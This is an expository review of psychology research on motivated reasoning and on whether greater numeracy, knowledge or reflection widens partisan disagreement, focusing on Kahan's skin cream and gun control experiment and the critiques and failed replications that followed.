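# Motivated reasoning and whether greater cognitive sophistication entrenches existing ideology

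## What motivated reasoning is, and why skill might make it worse

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion instead of a correct one. A smoker who finds fault with every study of lung cancer may be doing it, and so may a voter who accepts any statistic that flatters her party. Psychologists argued for decades over whether it exists, and a later dispute concerns who is most prone to it. Some studies find that well-informed people on the left and right disagree more than badly informed people do on questions of fact, such as whether gun laws reduce crime, even though we might expect knowledge and skill to protect people from motivated reasoning. People who score highest on standard tests of reflective reasoning are the most polarized over climate change and gun control, according to *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, an essay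 by the legal scholar Dan Kahan. Polarization here means a widening gap between the beliefs of opposed groups. Researchers call it a sophistication effect when political bias or disagreement is larger among more sophisticated people.

### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

Most later research takes its terms from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular answer. In Kunda's account, both kinds of goal work by influencing which memories people retrieve and which rules of inference they apply. People with an accuracy goal choose the rules they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal choose the rules they think most likely to produce the answer they want.

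Kunda argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". When they cannot make the case, they often give up the conclusion. A student who hopes to do well at university recalls her good marks more readily than her bad ones, perhaps adds a theory about why her personality suits academic work, and believes she has weighed the evidence fairly. She does not notice that she could also remember enough to argue the opposite.

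Critics in the 1970s objected that a person's prior belief, what he thought about the question before seeing the evidence, could explain his doubts without any motive. The smoker may doubt the health warnings because he already thought smoking was fairly safe. Kunda tried to rule this out in a 1987 study in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, consumption made no difference, and even among women the pattern appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. This combination of results is hard to explain by prior belief. Still, Kunda conceded that experiments on how people evaluate research were, as a group, open to that explanation, though she doubted that it could account for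 all of them.

Her review also undercuts the idea that bias is laziness. In one experiment from 1986, people read arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. Those who cared most about the issue thought about the arguments more thoroughly, and a higher share of their thoughts about the opposing side was hostile. They also held more extreme views to begin with, so Kunda called the result only suggestive. In another experiment, people had to judge how likely it was that a car in a hit-and-run accident was green, as a witness claimed. Most people who attempt this puzzle ignore how common green cars are, although a statistician would tell them to use that figure. When the experimenters asked participants to answer as the green car company's lawyer, they used it.

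Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that aims to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed it to explain why white men fear various risks less than women and minorities do. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explained the incentive for it. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change suffers no harm from the error, because nothing she does as a voter or consumer will alter the climate. If she breaks with her friends and colleagues over it, she may lose their trust and perhaps some of her livelihood. Siding with the group is therefore sensible for her, even though a society full of such people will be slow to agree on the facts. The incentive seldom arises, because very few factual questions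 become markers of group membership; Americans do not divide by party over antibiotics. As it stands, the argument also applies only to people whose opinions change nothing, so it does not cover policymakers.

### How researchers measure sophistication

"Cognitive sophistication" covers several abilities and kinds of knowledge, and the tests for them are not interchangeable. Numeracy, for example, is the ability and disposition to reason correctly with numbers. A widely used numeracy scale has eight problems of varying difficulty. *Revisiting the Open Sampling format* gives the example of calculating how many people out of 1,000 would be expected to get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%.

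Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a three-question test of this tendency. The first and best-known question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Of the 3,428 people who took the test, most of them university students, a third got every question wrong and 17% got all three right.

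Getting to 5 cents also takes some arithmetic. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, therefore scored separately whether people avoided the tempting answer and whether those who avoided it then found the right one. The second score accounted for the test's ability to predict good decisions about risk and money, and the first added nothing. A political bias that rises with scores on the reflection test may therefore be rising with numeracy.

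Researchers also test scientific knowledge, and political scientists usually test political knowledge with a quiz about institutions and officeholders. Steinmetz and Asbrock (2025), in *From political to democratic sophistication*, object that most studies now measure how many facts people can recall, although "political sophistication" originally meant how people organize their thinking about politics. On their view, finding a bias among high scorers on such a quiz shows that people who know a lot have it, but leaves open whether people who think well about politics do too. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to check which test was used whenever a study reports an effect of sophistication.

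### The two predictions

Kahan and colleagues compare two explanations of political disagreement over facts. Under the science comprehension thesis, people disagree because many of them understand evidence poorly and rely on quick intuition. Skill corrects this, so the most skilled members of opposed groups should disagree least. Under the identity-protective cognition thesis, skilled people have as much at stake in their group's position as anyone else and are better at defending it. They can find the flaw in a study that conflicts with their political identity, where a less skilled reader would have to accept the result. Disagreement between the groups should therefore grow with skill. When the skill is numeracy, this pattern is called motivated numeracy.

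Kunda's account makes the second prediction plausible. If people are limited by their ability to construct a justification, greater ability loosens that limit. But skill should also have the opposite effect, because a good reasoner is better at recognizing when a case is bad. Kunda reviewed persuasion studies in which people with a personal stake read arguments for policies they disliked, such as higher tuition fees. They processed the arguments more carefully than people without a stake did, and strong arguments persuaded them more. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

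The evidence is also mixed. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, found that the people highest in cognitive reflection were the most likely to reason in line with their ideology. Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, studied 12,490 people in 17 countries and found no strong evidence that political orientation changed the relation between analytic thinking and support for Covid precautions. That may only be because precautions had not become a sign of political loyalty in most of those countries. Open-minded thinking, a self-reported readiness to admit the limits of one's own knowledge, did predict support. It correlates only weakly with scores on the reflection test, so a person can be good at catching wrong answers without being very open to other people's views.

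### A gap, a bias and a hardening belief

To say that someone has reasoned badly from evidence, one needs a standard for reasoning well. The usual one is Bayes' rule. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E it reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(E | H) / P(E | not H)) × (P(H) / P(not H))

The odds a person should give a claim after seeing the evidence are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

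Suppose one person thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and another thinks it is 10% likely, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the first should move to 75% and the second to 25%. Both give the evidence the same weight and move in its direction, but the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50.

So a larger gap between groups does not prove that anyone has judged the evidence unfairly. Bias in judging evidence means grading the same study or argument more harshly when its conclusion is unwelcome. A person with this bias may still shift a little towards the result of a study they consider poor. Entrenchment, which is distinct from both, means becoming more confident in a starting view than the evidence warrants. It can happen among people who all agree, without any gap opening between them.

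Even people who judge opposing evidence harshly may not be engaging in motivated reasoning. Someone with good grounds for thinking that a law works has some reason to suspect an error in a study that finds it useless. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, sympathise with this defence, but also with the reply that someone who distorts every new fact to fit an old view can no longer learn from the world.

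### The first experiments

The best-known early experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), predates Kunda's article. Its subjects were 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firmly in favour of capital punishment and half firmly against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, and rated them on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted than the other by 3.1 points, while opponents rated it as worse by 1.8. Both groups also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views by about a point and a half.

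The students were less resistant at first. When opponents had seen only the result of the pro-deterrence study, they reported a shift of 0.4 points towards capital punishment. After they read the details of the method and a list of criticisms, they reported a shift of 0.9 points away from it. Supporters showed the opposite pattern with the other study, shifting away from capital punishment at first and then towards it. Kunda took this as a sign that people will accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it.

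Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online and got nearly the same ratings, which confirms the bias in judging evidence. But they reject the conclusion that the evidence hardened people's beliefs. One problem is that the students in the original experiment estimated how much their own views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization on capital punishment in such self-reports, while Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, judged actual movement from a moderate to a more extreme position to be infrequent. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found polarization. A more serious problem is that all 48 students saw the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for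 and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

None of this compares more and less sophisticated people, but Taber and Lodge did so in two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The students read arguments about affirmative action and gun control from real interest groups and parties, and were told to be even-handed. A 17-question quiz, with questions such as what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto, identified the most and least knowledgeable thirds. When students could choose which arguments to read, the most knowledgeable picked sources on their own side 70 to 75% of the time. When they had to rate arguments from both sides, the most knowledgeable favoured their own side on both topics in both experiments. The least knowledgeable did so only on gun control in the first experiment,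 where they were about as biased as the most knowledgeable. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views also spent a quarter to a half longer on arguments against their position. The thoughts that participants wrote down in the second experiment suggest that they used this time to argue back, since the opposing arguments drew mostly objections, especially from the knowledgeable.

Taber and Lodge measured students' attitudes with a six-item scale before and after the students rated arguments, which answers the complaint about self-reports. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third became 27% more extreme on average. But the least knowledgeable third also became more extreme in that task, and each comparison rests on a few dozen students or fewer. Guess and Coppock's main objection applies here too, because every group saw arguments. Taber and Lodge also classified arguments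 by the students' own attitudes, not by party, so we can't tell loyalty to a group from plain conviction. The experiments are good evidence that political knowledge can go with more biased judging, but much weaker evidence that it entrenches people's views.

A small, ideologically committed group that holds power might reflect on its values with the help of powerful AI advisers. The advisers would give the group more knowledge and better arguments than any participant in these experiments had, but it is similarly uncertain whether that would help correct its convictions or deepen them.

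## Surveys in which better-informed partisans disagree more

Taber and Lodge tested a few hundred students at one university. Researchers have mostly used surveys to find out whether political disagreement grows with knowledge in the wider public. Surveys reach many more people but usually record each person's views only once. The answer depends heavily on the issue and the country. Disagreement grows with knowledge most reliably on climate change in the United States.

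### Climate change in the United States

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults in January 2010. Participants rated the risk that climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity on a scale from 0 to 10. They also answered eight questions about basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 numeracy questions, including the bat-and-ball problem, which 12% got right. The main analysis combined the two tests into one score, so it can't separate the effect of scientific knowledge from that of numeracy.

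They grouped people by general outlook instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences of rank and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more collective responsibility. The average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal one who leaned Democratic.

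Across the whole sample, concern about the climate fell very slightly as scientific knowledge (r = −0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one) and numeracy (r = −0.09) rose. Concern rose with the combined score among egalitarian communitarians (r = 0.08) and fell with it among hierarchical individualists (r = −0.12). If people disagreed because they understood the science poorly, high scorers should have been more concerned overall, and the two groups should have converged as scores rose.

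These correlations are small, and outlook mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. Adding outlook to the statistical model raised the share of variation in concern that it explained from 1% to 30%, and allowing the effect of outlook to depend on test scores raised it only to 31%. The model implies that people with clearly opposed outlooks differed by about 4.7 points if their scores were fairly low (one standard deviation below average) and by about 5.6 points if their scores were fairly high, so most of the gap already exists among people who know little science.

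The same survey also covered nuclear power, and the gap was again wider among high scorers. But people of both outlooks worried less the more they knew, and concern fell faster among hierarchical individualists. This pattern is hard to explain as each side using its knowledge to defend its position, because egalitarian communitarians who knew more were further from the view their outlook favours than those who knew less.

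### Which issues show the pattern

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested whether better-educated liberals and conservatives disagree more on six issues, using the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans. They measured education by highest qualification, whether people had taken science courses at both school and college, and a test of scientific knowledge. The gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among the better educated on at least two of these measures for stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but on none of them for nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Gaps between religious liberals and fundamentalists were also wider among the better educated on stem cell research, the Big Bang and evolution, but not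 on climate change.

Some of the differences were substantial. Each step to the right on a seven-point political scale lowered the odds that someone accepted evolution, and lowered them by a further 24% among people who had taken science at school and college. For stem cell research, the interaction between politics and education accounted for only 1 or 2% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The figure for climate change and scientific knowledge was nearly 10%, but it comes from just 141 people. The wording of some questions also makes the results harder to interpret. To support stem cell research, for example, respondents had to agree that the government should pay for it, which a well-informed conservative might reject for reasons unrelated to science.

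Drummond and Fischhoff point out that nanotechnology and genetically modified food had caused controversy without becoming part of America's larger political and religious conflicts. This fits the argument that people have an incentive to protect a belief only if their group treats it as a mark of membership.

Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres suspected that researchers had generalized from a few unusual issues. For *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023), they questioned two American samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 topics that a separate group had judged politically divisive, including vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and the heritability of IQ. Their measure of cognitive sophistication combined cognitive reflection, openness to evidence against one's own opinions, and a tendency not to find randomly generated sentences profound.

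Most of the topics divided the parties very little, and more sophisticated people usually agreed more with the scientific position whichever party they supported. Of 68 correlations (17 topics, two parties and two samples), 40 were significantly positive, 22 were indistinguishable from zero and 6 were negative. In the larger sample, sophistication predicted acceptance of vaccines about equally well among Democrats (r = 0.46) and Republicans (r = 0.48). The exceptions were global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. In the larger sample, more sophisticated Democrats were more likely to accept global warming (r = 0.40) and more sophisticated Republicans were less likely to (r = −0.16), with the same split on the other two topics. In the smaller sample, the Republican correlations on all three topics were close to zero.

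Pennycook and colleagues conclude that there is only weak evidence for identity-protective cognition, because they found no topic on which sophistication pulled the parties in opposite directions in both samples. This test is stricter than that of Kahan and colleagues, who counted any widening of the gap, including the one on nuclear power, where both sides moved the same way. By the looser standard, the gap widened in both of Pennycook's samples on at least five topics: global warming, evolution, the Big Bang, the ambiguity of biological sex and the gender wage gap. In the smaller sample, these were also the five topics most closely tied to ideology. Counting openness to evidence as part of sophistication probably skewed the results too, since people who score high on it have already said that they change their minds when the evidence changes.

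The right standard depends on what we want to know. If sophistication is associated with more accurate beliefs in one party but not in the other, party loyalty may be cancelling the benefit of sophistication in the second party without making its sophisticated members less accurate. For a ruling group whose members share an ideology, the correlations within a party are more relevant than the gap between parties. These correlations suggest that more sophisticated members of a political camp usually hold more accurate beliefs about science, but that this advantage can disappear or reverse on the issues that most define the camp.

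Pennycook and colleagues also ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 participants, in which they measured only cognitive reflection. Participants rated their agreement with six arguments from 0 to 100, and they preferred arguments that fitted their party's position. In the larger experiment, this preference was 32 points stronger at the top of the reflection scale than at the bottom. Asking participants to read the arguments "through a political lens" reduced that difference by 27 points, whereas it should have increased the difference if reflective people use their skill to serve their politics. The smaller experiment gave similar but less clear results. Reflective people may have taken the instruction as a warning about their own bias, so the result counts against a simple version of the theory without refuting it.

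How much people want to be right may also affect how they use their reasoning skill. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, gave 470 Americans tests of cognitive reflection and asked how much they valued basing their beliefs on logic and evidence. More reflective conservatives accepted science more if they valued this highly, but less if they cared less about it. In both groups, acceptance changed by just under 0.2 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of reflection. Liberals showed no such contrast. This suggests that people use their skill to serve whichever goal they already have, but when Yilmaz and Ståhl surveyed another 512 people, they could not reproduce the basic result that reflection predicts acceptance of science better among those who value rationality.

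### Evidence from other countries

During the Covid pandemic, several countries faced the same scientific questions at once, but their politicians treated them differently. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2021) surveyed between 642 and 689 people in each country in March 2020. It combined tests of scientific knowledge, numeracy and cognitive reflection with the measure of resistance to profound-sounding nonsense. People who scored higher on these tests combined believed fewer of 21 false claims about the virus, with correlations of −0.34 in Canada, −0.40 in Britain and −0.46 in the United States. This held equally for liberals and conservatives in all three countries.

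The virus may not yet have had time to become a partisan issue, so the researchers surveyed another 697 Americans and 641 Britons in December. By then Americans had become more polarized, and there was some evidence that the gap was wider among the more sophisticated. Even so, sophisticated people on both sides held fewer misperceptions and were less hesitant about vaccination than less sophisticated people. The 17-country survey by Maglić and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

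On immigration, by contrast, more numerate people with opposed outlooks disagreed more. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (Savadori, Dickson and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 551 residents of Trento, in northern Italy, classified by the same kind of outlook that Kahan and colleagues had used. On a five-point scale of attitudes to immigration, the estimated gap between people with opposed outlooks was 0.2 points among those who got none of five numeracy questions right and 0.9 points among those who got all five right. The gap was also wider among people who knew more about economics or science.

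In Savadori and colleagues' regressions, egalitarian communitarians viewed immigration more favourably the more they knew, while the views of hierarchical individualists hardly varied with knowledge. Savadori and colleagues nonetheless describe informed people on both sides as more extreme. Since these attitudes mix facts with values, we can't say which side's informed members were closer to the truth.

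*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (Kotz, Giese and colleagues, 2026) compared 714 politicians with 18,281 citizens in Australia, Israel and six European countries. People on the right were less convinced that humans cause climate change, especially if they were politicians. But the divide was no larger among people with a university education than among those without one (β = −0.01, p = 0.53).

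Kotz and colleagues had so many participants that they would probably have noticed any important effect. But their measure was whether people had a degree, which is only a rough indication of skill or knowledge. In Drummond and Fischhoff's small sample, the political gap on climate change widened with science courses and scientific knowledge but not significantly with general education. However, Drummond and Fischhoff also cite several earlier American surveys in which the gap did widen with education, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference between countries.

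Of these surveys, only the one in Trento clearly found that better-informed partisans disagree more outside the United States. Within the United States, the pattern is common on climate change and on the origins of humanity and the universe, but rare on medical questions and food. If this held generally, a committed political group would have little trouble thinking clearly about most subjects, and would struggle mainly with the beliefs that set it apart from its opponents.

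### Why a survey cannot show that skill is the cause

A wider gap among better-informed partisans doesn't show that skill widened it, let alone that skill entrenched anyone's views. A survey that questions people once can't show how their views have changed or what evidence they have seen. An informed group can also be both more accurate and more divided. According to *Understanding factual belief polarization*, highly educated citizens are less likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, yet their views on it are most closely associated with their ideology.

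Informed people differ from uninformed people in other ways that could produce the same pattern. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that informed people may know better what their side believes. A conservative who has never heard that other conservatives doubt climate change has no group position to adopt, however loyal he is. This would also explain why opinions on genetically modified food did not split, since neither side had a well-known position to follow.

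Informed partisans may also follow more political news and get it from different sources. In the American Covid survey of March 2020, trust in conservative outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart strongly predicted misperceptions (β = 0.34). Once Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues controlled for trust in the media, political conservatism no longer predicted misperceptions (β = 0.07). Two people who each believed their usual sources could come to disagree more without either of them judging evidence unfairly. But this evidence is also correlational, and people may come to trust an outlet because it agrees with them.

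Overconfidence may also explain the pattern. Drummond and Fischhoff cite surveys in which polarization also rises with how much people think they know, which is hard to attribute to superior skill. In their own data, knowledge of the subject, measured with a short quiz about the polar regions, had no detectable effect on the gap in views on climate change, but a sample of 141 people is too small to settle the question. Commitment could also lead to knowledge, since people who care about a political issue have a reason to read about it.

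Some of the pattern may come from how researchers measure ability. Savadori and colleagues describe a Covid study in which numeracy appeared to widen the ideological gap, but the effect disappeared once the analysis included verbal ability. Careless respondents can also create a false pattern, because they do badly on the tests and give almost random opinions, which makes low scorers look less partisan than they are. In the larger of the two samples in the 17-topic study, nearly half the participants failed at least one attention check. Pennycook and colleagues kept them in the analysis, but report very similar correlations among those who passed and those who failed.

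Fischer, Huff and Said (2022), in *Polarized climate change beliefs*, tested the proposed mechanism more directly. If scientific knowledge increases motivated reasoning, knowledgeable Americans should be especially prone to interpret climate evidence in their side's favour and to revise their beliefs in a biased way. They found the usual correlation between scientific knowledge and polarization, but little support for the idea that knowledge drives motivated reasoning. This finding weakens the case for the mechanism more than any of the rival explanations does, because the study separated how people handle evidence from the opinions they already held.

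When Carnegie Mellon University announced Fischhoff's results, he said, "We can only speculate about the underlying causes." Kahan and colleagues had also been cautious in 2012, calling their explanation provisional and saying it needed experimental testing. They later tried to test it using invented data about skin cream and gun control.

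## The skin cream and gun control experiment

In April and May 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults one problem each, online, that took some arithmetic to solve correctly. Everyone saw the same four numbers, but some people read that they showed the effects of a skin cream and others that they showed the effects of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. If skill with numbers protects people from political bias, the most numerate participants should have done about equally well on both topics. The researchers released a working paper in September 2013 and published the journal article in 2017.

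### The table and its two traps

In the skin cream problem, participants read that researchers had given a new cream to one group of patients with rashes but not to another. Two weeks later the researchers counted how many people in each group had got better and how many had got worse. One version gave participants the counts below, without the percentages.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
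|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than people who didn't, or more likely to get worse. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 (about 75%) improved. Of the 128 who didn't, 107 (about 84%) improved, so the people who used the cream did worse.

Most people who attempt such problems take one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, see that far more cream users got better than got worse, and conclude that the cream works. But rashes often clear up without treatment, and the top row doesn't show how many would have. Others look only at the left column, where 223 people improved with the cream and 107 without it, and overlook that the cream group was more than twice as large. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts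 give the wrong answer. As Yu and Opfer (2024) point out in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, someone who relies on the raw counts therefore does worse than someone who guesses.

### The four versions

Another version of the skin cream problem had the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so 223 cream users had got worse and 75 had got better. In this version the cream helped, because 25% of its users improved and only 16% of the other patients did, but it looks harmful because most of its users got worse.

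The remaining two versions concerned guns. Participants read that a city government was unsure whether a ban on concealed handguns would reduce crime by leading fewer people to carry weapons, or increase it by making it harder for law-abiding people to defend themselves. They then saw how many cities with and without such a ban had a fall or rise in crime over the following year.

| Version | Cities with a ban: crime fell / rose | Cities without a ban: crime fell / rose | Answer from the shortcuts | Right answer |
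|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban reduced crime | 75 / 223 | 21 / 107 | Ban increased crime | Ban reduced crime |
| Ban increased crime | 223 / 75 | 107 / 21 | Ban reduced crime | Ban increased crime |

Each participant saw only one of the four versions. The arithmetic is equally hard in all of them, so its difficulty can't explain any difference between how liberals and conservatives perform on the same gun table. Kahan and colleagues assumed that liberal Democrats would prefer to find that the ban reduced crime and that conservative Republicans would prefer the opposite. They placed participants on a political scale that combined their party with how liberal or conservative they said they were.

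The numeracy test had nine questions, including all three from Frederick's cognitive reflection test, so it measured the habit of checking an intuitive answer as well as skill with numbers. The average participant got 3.7 questions right. Participants on the conservative side of the scale got 0.3 more questions right, on average, than those on the liberal side.

### What participants answered

Across the four versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream versions, even in the top half for numeracy, only 48% were right. Only the top tenth, who had answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, did well on these versions, with 75% right. On the gun versions, 57% of the top tenth were right.

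Splitting the gun results by party shows where the numerate participants went wrong. The percentages below are estimated chances of a right answer, calculated from the published coefficients of Kahan and colleagues' statistical model, for someone who answered three or seven numeracy questions correctly. The partisans are people one standard deviation to either side of the political average.

| Version | Participant | Low numeracy (3 of 9) | High numeracy (7 of 9) |
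|---|---|---|---|
| Cream helped | Average politics | 35% | 64% |
| Cream did harm | Average politics | 26% | 63% |
| Ban reduced crime | Liberal Democrat (concordant) | 40% | 72% |
| Ban reduced crime | Conservative Republican (discordant) | 19% | 20% |
| Ban increased crime | Conservative Republican (concordant) | 63% | 86% |
| Ban increased crime | Liberal Democrat (discordant) | 35% | 46% |

More numerate subjects did much better on the skin cream table, where the parties hardly differed. They also did better on the gun control table when the right answer suited their politics, but had a much smaller advantage, or none, when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues estimate that less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points (±10) more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among highly numerate partisans the gap was 45 points (±14), and this 20-point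 increase is the motivated numeracy effect.

The estimated 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. Only about one participant in ten scored seven or more on the numeracy test, which leaves roughly 14 people of each political leaning in each version. The claim that numeracy brought no meaningful advantage on discordant tables is also uncertain. The estimated advantage was 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, but the margins of error were 16 and 20 points, so the true advantage could have been substantial. This uncertainty matters more because most later attempts to repeat the experiment have not found the effect. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) notes these results and reports another failure to replicate it.

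The experiment also measured how participants interpreted one invented study, rather than what they believed about gun bans. A liberal can accept that a particular table counts against gun bans while still thinking that bans work. The results therefore bear on bias in judging evidence, but don't directly show whether anyone's views became more entrenched.

### Checking only the unwelcome answer

Kahan and colleagues think that the numerate people who got the problem wrong stopped at a welcome but incorrect answer, and so never discovered the unwelcome correct one. A common interpretation of the results is instead that these people worked out the correct answer, disliked it and refused to accept it. According to Mother Jones (2013), for example, people who were very good at maths "suddenly got really stupid if they didn't like the answer they got".

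For example, a highly numerate liberal might see the version in which the ban reduced crime. She first notices that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, so the ban seems to have backfired. She doesn't like this conclusion, so she looks again and works out that crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and only 16% of those without. She gives the right answer, which is also the one she hoped for. If she had seen the other gun table, the ban would have seemed at first glance to work. She would have been satisfied, done no calculation and given the wrong answer.

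A less numerate liberal reacts the same way to the first glance. But when he dislikes the result and looks again, he often can't do the calculation, so he is more likely to be left with the unwelcome answer. On the other table, he accepts his first impression, as she does, and makes the same mistake. This would explain why numeracy improves performance only on concordant tables and so widens the gap between parties.

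The results rule out the cruder explanation that partisans pick whichever answer their side prefers without looking at the data. If everyone had done this, less numerate people would have been right as often as highly numerate people on tables that supported their own side. Instead, high numeracy raised the chance of a right answer on those tables by 21 percentage points for conservatives and 32 for liberals.

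Some earlier evidence suggests that people check claims selectively. Erica Dawson, one of the experiment's designers, had studied the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people fail because they look for cards that would confirm the rule instead of cards that could refute it. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan gave some people a rule that implied they would die early, or one that supported a threatening stereotype. People with such a reason to want the rule to be false solved the puzzle far more often than others did.

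If people make biased errors because they don't check their first reading of the data, they should make fewer when they have to consider more than one. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that numerate people who had to compare competing interpretations more often chose the correct one, even when it was unwelcome. This supports the idea that checking matters, but because their study failed to reproduce the original effect, it doesn't show that checking explains the 2013 results.

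### Whether the mechanism needs a motive

In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan says that experiments on reasoning skill have "caught" people "in the act" of using that skill to protect their identities. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre deny that the skin cream and gun control experiment caught anyone doing this. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), they accept the proposed mechanism for the sake of argument and ask which step in it is motivated reasoning.

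Their argument depends on Kahan's own definition. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan models a person as reasoning in a politically motivated way when she gives evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits her group. In terms of Bayes' rule, she adjusts the number by which the evidence should multiply her odds. Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which she adjusts that number to fit what she already believes.

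A numerate liberal who looks again at an unwelcome table does the same calculation she would do for the skin cream, and gets it right. Her motive prompted her to reason but did not distort her reasoning. When she sees a welcome table, she takes a shortcut that most people take with any table, and does no further reasoning that a motive could distort. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that even if the numeracy effect is real, it does not support the identity-protective cognition thesis. They don't think it supports the science comprehension thesis either, since that thesis predicts no such effect.

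Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also identify a gap in Kahan and colleagues' explanation, which is that numerate people don't check a welcome answer because it doesn't threaten them. The skin cream problem doesn't threaten them either, yet many of them check their answer to it. Some commentators have filled the gap by supposing that numerate people sense how threatening the right answer is and hold back. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre attribute this view to the philosopher Neil Levy and point out that it can't be correct, because people would have to do the calculation to find the threat.

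In the estimates above, averaged over the two versions of each table, highly numerate people were right about 64% of the time on skin cream, 79% on concordant gun tables and 33% on discordant ones. Compared with skin cream, they lost about twice as much accuracy when their first impression was welcome as they gained when it was unwelcome. The margins of error are wide, and guns differ from skin cream in other ways, but the part of the mechanism that Kahan and colleagues leave unexplained seems to account for most of the effect.

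Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may avoid the calculation because they fear what they will find. In their view, these people would be avoiding reasoning, much as someone might avoid a newspaper they expect to disagree with, rather than engaging in motivated reasoning.

That conclusion relies on Kahan's narrow definition of motivated reasoning. In Kunda's broader account, people with a directional goal choose the rules of inference most likely to give them the answer they want. A person fits this description well if she uses a crude rule when she likes the result and a careful rule when she doesn't, even if she applies both rules correctly. So the objection works against Kahan's definition but not against the ordinary idea that people's wishes influence their reasoning.

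A harder problem for Kahan is that the mechanism works equally well in people who don't wish for a particular result. An accountant who expects a company to have made a profit will recheck a total that shows a loss, even if she doesn't care how the company does, and will probably not recheck one that shows the expected profit. In the same way, a liberal who already believes that gun bans work will be surprised by a table that seems to show the opposite and will look for a mistake. If the table seems to confirm her belief, she has less reason to check it than she would a table about a skin cream she knows nothing about. This explanation also fills the gap that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre found.

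One of the experiment's results supports this explanation. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 points (±12) more likely to find the right answer when the ban had increased crime than when it had reduced it. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that many people of all political views expected the ban to be ineffective, and were therefore less willing to trust a first impression that it had worked. If so, an expectation that had little to do with party affected these answers about as much as party affected those of less numerate participants.

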